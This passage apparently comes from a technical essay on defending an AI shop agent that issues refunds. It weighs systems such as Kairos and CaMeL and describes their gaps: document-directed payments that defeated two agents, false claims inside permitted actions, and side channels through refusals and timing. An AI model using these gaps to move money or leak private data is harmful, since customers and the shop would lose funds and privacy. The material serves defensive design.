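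Neither system would settle all three cases on ticket 4182. Tether doesn't yet count actions, and Kairos's tested policies had no rule about totals, so the shop still needs its atomic counter. Both systems evaluate the agent by its own activity, so neither would detect that the courier had delivered the parcel unless the agent checked. The payment system still has to check the order.

### Permitted actions that do harm

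The agent may refund £60 to a customer who has reported five lost parcels this year and received all of them. The amount, the card and the order are right, but the refund is still a bad decision. The shop could add a rule that sends repeated claims to a person, but it can write rules only for problems it has thought of. For other problems, it depends on the agent's judgement and on staff who review a sample of closed tickets.

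False content is just as hard to catch. A refund request can give the permitted reason "lost" when the parcel was only late, and a reply to the right customer may promise £600 that the shop will never pay. A label can show that a statement came from the customer, but not whether it is true. The document-directed payments that defeated both CaMeL and Garby and colleagues' agent are also examples of this problem, because the user had told the agent to trust the document. The shop should check important facts against its own records, such as the courier's delivery status. It can also fill a template with the payment system's result to produce the sentence about the refund, and let the agent write the apology.

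Information can also leak without appearing in any field. Whether a system refuses a request, how many calls an agent makes and how long they take may each depend on private data, as can the number of rows a search returns. Hempel and colleagues exclude such channels from the attacks that Kairos is meant to stop. Garby and colleagues' proof doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. Limits on repeated attempts can slow these leaks, but a single refusal can still reveal something.
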